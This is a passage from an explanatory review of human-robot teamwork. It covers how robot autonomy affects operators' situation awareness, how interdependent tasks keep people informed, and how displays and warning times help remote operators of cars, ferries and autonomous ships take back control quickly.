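3. It found or delivered a colour on command and chose which rooms to search.
4. It did everything after a single command.

The agent never made a mistake, so misplaced trust could not explain a poor result. It reported only that it had finished a command.

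Students ranked the more autonomous versions of the agent as less demanding, but also ranked themselves as less aware of what the agent was doing and would do next. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance. The most autonomous version did not clearly slow the team down. Teams were fastest on average at an intermediate level of autonomy, but the differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). The researchers point out that 83 percent of the students were fastest with a version that was less than fully autonomous. This is weak evidence, because 75 percent would be expected if the four versions did not differ in their effect on speed.

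The errors support the argument better. The fully autonomous agent got in the student's way at doors far more often than the others. Teams lost only ten blocks in the experiment, five with the fully autonomous agent and three with the least autonomous one. Fifteen of the 24 students thought they had done best with the third version, and only four chose the fourth.

The experiment did not test whether support for interdependence would have restored the students' awareness, because the researchers deliberately left out nearly all such support at every level. The students lost track even though they and the agent were already working on one shared sequence of blocks, so a shared goal is apparently not enough if the partners can't exchange information about it.

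People tell each other about their progress and what they have found when they can. In an earlier pilot, twelve people played the same game in all-human teams and could talk freely. About 60 percent of their messages reported progress or described what was in a room, although they could have finished the task without those messages. When the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress reports became the most common type of message. The pilot was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests what information the silent agent left out.

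### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three ways in which work can connect people. These also apply to an engineer and a pipe-inspection robot.

A robot and an engineer do pooled work if the robot inspects the northern pipes while the engineer inspects the southern ones. Each produces part of the final report, and each can continue without the other. If the robot jams at ten in the morning, the engineer may not find out until the end of the day.

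The work is sequential if the robot films all the pipes and the engineer then looks for cracks in the pictures. The engineer depends on the robot and will notice when the pictures stop arriving, though a backlog could hide this for hours. Old pictures also show little about where the robot is now.

In reciprocal work, the person and the robot repeatedly depend on each other's results. For example, the robot films a stretch of pipe, the engineer marks a suspicious weld, and the robot goes back to measure it. The measurement determines which valve the engineer closes, and that determines where the robot can go next. If the robot stops, the engineer knows what it was trying to do because they worked with it a few minutes earlier.

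Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, consider Thompson's types too coarse for people and robots working closely together. They distinguish hard dependence, without which the work can't go on, from soft dependence, which offers a chance to do it better. The engineer's need for pictures is a hard dependence. A message that the robot has found water in the next section creates a soft one, because the engineer could manage without it but might change plans after reading it. Most messages in the all-human pilot were of the soft kind.

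### Schuster and Jentsch's propositions

Schuster and Jentsch applied these ideas directly to the out-of-the-loop problem. They make three propositions:

- Designers should measure operators' situation awareness and use it to judge and improve a robot system.
- High autonomy need not lead to poor awareness if the tasks of person and robot are highly interdependent.
- High autonomy will lead to poor awareness if their tasks hardly depend on each other.

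With interdependent tasks, operators would learn about the robot while getting on with their own work, instead of having to choose between the two.

People often use robots to stay away from danger, and working closely with a robot would seem to bring them back to it. Schuster and Jentsch suggest that person and robot can share information even where their physical work must stay apart. In their example, a person and a robot on a reconnaissance mission watch separate areas. If these are rooms in the same building, the people the robot is watching may affect those the human is watching, so the person and robot need each other's reports and the work is reciprocal. If the rooms are in separate buildings, the work is only pooled. The robot could be equally autonomous in both cases.

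Schuster and Jentsch ran no experiment and offered these propositions as hypotheses that future research would have to confirm. The research they cite on human teams does not consistently link interdependence to better performance. A meta-analysis by LePine and colleagues found that good teamwork matters more to a team's results when its members depend on each other more. Interdependence may therefore help a robot team that communicates well but harm one that communicates poorly.

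### A rescue robot that needs help

The most direct test came nine years later, in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022). Seventy-two people worked with a simulated robot to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order within ten minutes. Everyone did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and their own drop-off point. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight victims and one drop-off point, and the robot had to ask for help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls.

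Each participant had a robot with one of four communication styles. The researchers paused each task twice and asked eight questions about the robot, as in SAGAT. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Robot's communication | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, except to ask for help | 18% | 56% |
| Reported what it was doing | 42% | 59% |
| Also explained why | 47% | 71% |
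| Explained less once it had given a reason or time was short | 44% | 69% |

Awareness was higher with every style when the work was interdependent. The 18 percent is about what guessing would produce, since most questions had five possible answers. People working beside a silent robot with a separate job evidently knew almost nothing about it.

The size of the improvement is doubtful, though, because three of the eight questions differed between the versions. In the interdependent version, two of these asked which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify, and its requests for help revealed the answers. The three questions made up 37.5 percentage points of the score. In the extreme case where participants got all three wrong in one version and right in the other, the change of questions would explain nearly all of the increase for the silent robot and all of it for the others. Verhagen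 and colleagues think it more likely that people paid closer attention because they needed to, which is plausible, but identical questions would have tested this much better.

In the interdependent version, average workload also rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100, while team performance and trust in the robot fell. This was probably due partly to the robot's new limitations, since people may trust a robot less when it can't lift a patient, and partly to the single delivery order, which could leave one partner waiting for the other.

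As in the human teams, awareness seemed to matter more when the partners depended on each other. Each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance in the interdependent version and 0.10 more in the other. These are correlations, so they don't show that awareness caused better performance. The robot never broke down in either version, so the experiment did not test whether better-informed people would have rescued it sooner.

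### Two operators and eight robots

*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) used real robots to test a related idea, that operators stay in the loop if they can act on both the overall goal and its details. Fourteen pairs of students directed eight robots in building a simple structure. The robots had to carry two objects across a room and then push them precisely into place.

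The students used a tablet that laid virtual objects over the camera picture. They could drag a virtual object to its destination and let the robots work out how to move the real one, or drag a single robot into position. In the mixed version, both students could use either method anywhere in the room. In the other version, one student could only set destinations for the objects during transport, and the other could only direct individual robots during placement. Every pair tried both versions in random order.

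With fixed roles, one operator made many more inputs than the other and was active more of the time. The mixed version had no clear imbalance. Pairs in that version chose to work in parallel, and a student who finished early often helped the other.

Patel and Pinciroli measured awareness by asking the students to rank the two versions on questions about the situation and their own attention. Their scores imply that 13 of the 14 students who handled transport found the mixed version more mentally demanding, but only nine said they gained more information. Among the 14 who handled placement, five found it more demanding and six said they gained more information. The researchers read the transport operators' answers as a sign of engagement, but an operator can be busier without being better informed.

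Students trusted their partners more in the mixed version, but their trust in the robots rose less clearly. Median completion time was 7.93 minutes in the mixed version and 10.63 minutes with fixed roles, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Twenty-five of the 28 students preferred the mixed version.

This is only a partial test of interdependence. The versions differed both in what the students could control and in whether they had fixed roles, and Patel and Pinciroli consider the roles the important difference. With fixed roles, one student had to get an object across the room before the other could place it, but this dependence did not keep the transport operator busy. The results support giving people enough to do and letting them help each other, but they provide little evidence about whether needing a robot's work keeps people aware of it.

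Broader research tentatively supports this approach. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of people working with AI. It recommends that designers of robot teams help people and robots coordinate over time and not simply divide the work between them. The review does not formally grade the quality of the studies, and it calls for longer ones in real workplaces.

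### The price of needing each other

Like partial control, required interaction uses up time that autonomy was meant to save. A 30-second exchange every ten minutes takes little time and keeps the operator informed about one robot, but the same exchanges with 20 robots would take up all of the operator's time.

Hard dependence also makes the robot depend on the person. If the pipe robot can't continue until the engineer has judged a weld, it has to stop while the engineer is at lunch. Soft dependence avoids this and scales better, because the robot carries on whether or not anyone reads its message. But a busy operator can then ignore the robot and end up out of the loop again.

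For interdependence to help with a rescue, the person and robot also have to exchange information while the robot is working well. A robotaxi that requests help from its remote staff at a strange junction depends on their answer, but only once it is stuck, so they aren't kept informed beforehand.

Designers would do better to look for reasons for such exchanges in the existing work, since invented ones would probably just annoy people. The hospital technician was restocking a supply room, and the robot could have been bringing some of the supplies. Messages about which items were on the way, and which were late because a bed was blocking the corridor, would have helped the technician decide which shelf to fill next. The technician would also have learned from them where the robot was and what had delayed it, but not that the drawer was unlocked, because that information wasn't needed for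 restocking.

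## Bringing an absent operator back quickly

Messages about late supplies would have helped the technician follow one robot, but an operator with 20 or 40 robots can't follow them all. Designers can instead accept that the operator will be out of the loop when a robot calls for help, and try to shorten the time the operator needs to catch up.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe such a return for automated cars. The car notifies a remote operator while bringing itself to a safe stop. The operator connects, assesses the situation, takes over once the car is in a safe state, and chooses between remote driving and remote assistance. After handing control back, the operator watches the car drive for a while before disconnecting.

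Assessing the situation involves several tasks that need different information. The table divides the whole return into six steps.

| Step | What the operator does | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices the call and decides whether to drop other work | Which robot is calling, how urgent the problem is and how long the robot can wait |
| Orient | Finds out where the robot is and what is around it | A map, live pictures, the direction of each camera and the last minute of video |
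| Diagnose | Works out why the robot needs help | What it was trying to do, what changed and which parts still work |
| Decide | Chooses a response | The options, their likely results and what the robot will do if nobody answers |
| Act | Carries out the response | Which controls are active and whether the robot has received the command |
| Hand back | Returns control and checks that the robot can continue | Who is in control, what the robot will do next and whether the cause has gone |

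A continuous transparency display would also show much of this information, but a returning operator has to take it in from the beginning, often in a hurry.

A display can speed up one step without speeding up the others. A louder alarm, for example, doesn't speed up diagnosis, which can take the longest. In 2004 Scholtz and colleagues reported on field trials of partly autonomous vehicles in several kinds of terrain. Remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when a vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too bumpy, but 162 seconds on average when it asked for help without giving a cause. The missing explanation may not account for the whole difference, because problems that a vehicle can't identify are probably also harder for people.

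### What a driver has and a remote operator lacks

A driver who has been reading in an automated car is out of the loop but still feels the car brake, hears the rain and may have glanced at the road a minute ago. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found that drivers took back control in 2.72 seconds on average, with averages for individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgent situations generally made drivers faster, and demanding side tasks tended to make them slower. These times cover only the period until the driver starts to control the car, which may be before the driver understands what is going on.

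A remote operator who joins midway has to work out from a screen where the car is, what the weather is like, how fast the car is going, how other people are moving and what the car was about to do. Flat pictures contain fewer depth cues, and speed is hard to judge without feeling the car accelerate. The operator has some advantages, such as cameras on every side and reports from nearby vehicles.

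In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout of the traffic. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video for this, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. A remote operator opening a camera feed has much the same task, and must also find out why the car stopped.

The operator can also misread the pictures. Yanco and Drury describe an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned the robot's camera and forgot to turn it back. The operator drove the robot into the crowd, thinking the camera was facing forwards when it was pointing 90 degrees to the left.

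Designers can restore some of the missing cues. Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a remote workstation with a panoramic view and spatial audio, which researchers tested on a small autonomous ferry in Norway. But each extra cue also takes attention, so adding more won't always bring the operator back faster.

### Porathe's display for autonomous ships

Ships suit this approach because they can sail for days without needing anyone. In *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2022) recalls planning a remote centre for crewless merchant ships in the European project MUNIN (2012–2015). The plan was based on about 100 ships and three control rooms with six operators each. Each operator would monitor six ships on the open ocean, spending ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each one to check its main readings.

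The designers meant these rounds to keep operators in the loop, but the rounds could do so only in part. If a ship called for help at a random moment, the operator would have a one in six chance of already looking at it. Otherwise the operator would have last checked it 25 minutes earlier on average, and a ship at 18 knots travels 7.5 nautical miles in that time. Actual centres are still well short of the plan. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a whole Norwegian centre has supervised three ships at once for the first time.

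Porathe expects alertness to be a bigger problem than the number of ships, because operators' minds wander during long, uneventful watches. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against making anyone only monitor for more than 20 minutes at a time, but a quiet night watch over an empty ocean would last for hours.

Porathe therefore proposes a Quickly Getting into the Loop Display, which opens when a ship's automation detects a problem and needs an operator's attention. Its layout is standardised so that operators can learn where to look. In Porathe's sketch, another ship is approaching from the port side. Under the collision rules it should give way, but it hasn't started to. The display contains:

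- an icon for the kind of problem, in this case showing the other ship's type, size and angle
- a countdown to the automation's own manoeuvre, with 36 seconds left
- symbols for daylight, visibility, wind and current
- a short text with the problem, the rule that applies and the planned manoeuvre, which the operator can also start at once
- a map or camera picture

A yellow, orange or red border indicates whether this is information, a warning or an alarm.

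The countdown matters most, because when it reaches zero the ship carries out its plan or enters a fail-safe mode, even if the operator is slow or the connection has failed. An operator who returns late loses only the chance to improve on that plan, which is harmless if the plan is good.

If the plan is bad, 36 seconds is very little time. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether a return takes "six seconds or six minutes", and thinks that someone who has been busy with another vessel will probably need minutes. An operator who arrives with 36 seconds left may be able to do little more than accept the plan, which is the passive role that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness.

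In 2022, Porathe called the display a work in progress and left testing to future studies. The 2023 paper presents it as an example sketch and reports no test. A sea trial in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) examined a similar situation with a different interface. Five participants played a captain responsible for ten ferries from a shore centre. When an anomaly appeared on one vessel, they had to think aloud while monitoring it and, if necessary, taking control of a real research vessel. Such a trial can reveal what people find confusing, but with five participants it can't establish how much time a display saves.

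### Seconds or minutes

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested how people cope when time is short. Thirty-two people supervised simulated vessels and had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and the second time participants had to detect the event themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it.

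Participants performed worse when they had less time, three vessels instead of one, or no decision-support software. Monitoring passively for thirty minutes instead of five affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on their performance. Experienced navigators did no better overall than gamers.

These results give some support to helping operators return to control, since the time available and the decision support seemed to matter more than how long people had been watching. However, half an hour is short compared with a real watch, and 32 people is a small sample for comparing five factors.

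People called in from elsewhere take longer. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. To a master who has been asleep or doing paperwork, the ship has in effect been running by itself. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, compared with 6.1 minutes for a routine call. A few estimated up to 10 minutes for an emergency.

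When asked about their most stressful call, ship masters recalled needing 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available. More experienced masters did not report shorter times. These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, so they are only a rough guide to remote operation.

An operator at a console would avoid the walk but would have no officer to explain the problem. Of 37 masters who rated their most stressful call, 27 considered the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and automatic messages. An officer can mention something odd that no alarm covers and answer the master's questions. A display that replaces the officer would have to do much better than those alarms.

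The times differ, from under 3 seconds in a car to about 3 minutes on a ship, partly because the researchers measured different things. The drivers only had to start steering or braking, while the ships' masters had to be ready to make decisions. If a designer allowed a remote operator only the drivers' average time, the operator could touch the controls but might not know what to do with them.

### How early a warning must come

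*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. One of its requirements for failure recovery is that early warnings of a failure should use estimates of how long the person needs to adjust to the change in workload. A designer who follows it would have the robot alert the operator at least that long before the expected failure, not just when it detects a problem.

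The rule is much older than the taxonomy, which takes it from the FAA's design standard, whose latest revision is Ahlstrom (2016), *Human Factors Design Standard*. The FAA's 2003 chapter already included the rule and cited research from 1990 as its source. The chapter also states that advance warning is sometimes impossible and that designers may not know how long a person needs.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to orient and 10 seconds to act, and a robot gives a warning 15 seconds before it reaches a situation it can't handle. The operator will finish 15 seconds too late. The warning is useless unless the robot can hold a safe state, for example by standing still, for those 15 seconds:

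*holding time* ≥ *orienting time* + *acting time* − *warning time* = 20 + 10 − 15 = 15 seconds

This is the best case, in which the operator is free and needs no extra time for diagnosis. If the operator first has to spend 40 seconds finishing another robot's call, the robot must hold for 55 seconds. If diagnosis then takes as long as it did for the unexplained failures in the trials by Scholtz and colleagues, the robot will wait for minutes. Designers should therefore plan for slow returns and busy periods, because a warning based on the average time will often come too late.

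Some cars on sale don't give even a driver behind the wheel enough time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations where their automation let them drift out of their lane. The takeover alert came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. A driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds would have responded more than two seconds after the car left its lane.

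Warning earlier requires the robot to predict further ahead, so it will raise more false alarms. Another approach is to match the robot's behaviour to the operator's availability. Porathe suggests "operator readiness levels", which would state how long an operator may take to respond during each part of a shift. A ship in open water could share its operator with several other ships and allow a long response time, while a ship entering a port would need an operator who can respond almost at once. The automation would adapt to the current level, presumably by requesting help earlier or keeping further from danger when the operator was likely to be slow.

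Few specifications appear to cover how to bring an absent operator back quickly. In a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, Mavridou and colleagues found only one about failure recovery and three about starting or restarting a system. Another 15 concerned keeping or putting a robot in a safe state, so designers have thought more about how a robot should wait than about how a person should get it going again.

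### Safe states, wrong summaries and rare practice

Some robots, such as drones in flight, can't simply stop and wait for an operator. Others can enter a state that protects the machine but may endanger everyone who depends on it.

In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board. Its engines had too little lubricating oil, and as the ship rolled, the oil sloshed and set off the sensors. The engines shut down automatically, which was the safe state for them but left the ship drifting towards the rocks. The crew restarted the engines after about half an hour, when the ship was roughly one ship's length from running aground.

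Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to keep the engines running until the ship reached sheltered water, despite the risk to the machinery. The display would therefore offer alternatives such as "Defer engine shutdown". But an operator would have to recognise quickly that this was the right choice, and a summary of the latest alarm might not be enough. Between five and nine that morning, the engines had set off 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. These alarms were the best clue that the oil level was too low for rough seas, but Porathe's list of display elements does not include an alarm history. The FAA chapter recommends identifying the first alarm in a series, and Waymo's remote assistants can rewind the video for similar reasons.

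A summary can also describe the wrong failure. Porathe acknowledges that the display works only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly, and that it won't open if the automation hasn't detected a problem. A mistaken summary that shows no uncertainty could be worse than none, because a hurried operator might accept its diagnosis without checking. Adding camera pictures and raw readings would help the operator check the summary, but would also slow the operator's return.

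Finally, an operator who gets back into the loop in time still has to know what to do. Porathe doubts that remote operators who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could steer a ship entirely by hand. They could instead set a heading and speed or drag points on a route, and let the automation handle the ship's movements. These simpler controls require less skill, but the operator still has to diagnose the problem and choose the right heading.

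The FAA chapter recommends regular periods of manual control to maintain skills and help people recover from failures. This would mostly give a remote operator practice at acting. To practise the whole return, operators would have to be called away from other work, without notice, to a simulated robot that has already failed. Some of the failures should be rare, since an operator with 20 robots gets plenty of practice with common ones, and the summary should be wrong in some drills. The drills would also show how long returns take, including the slow ones, which designers need to know to set their warnings.
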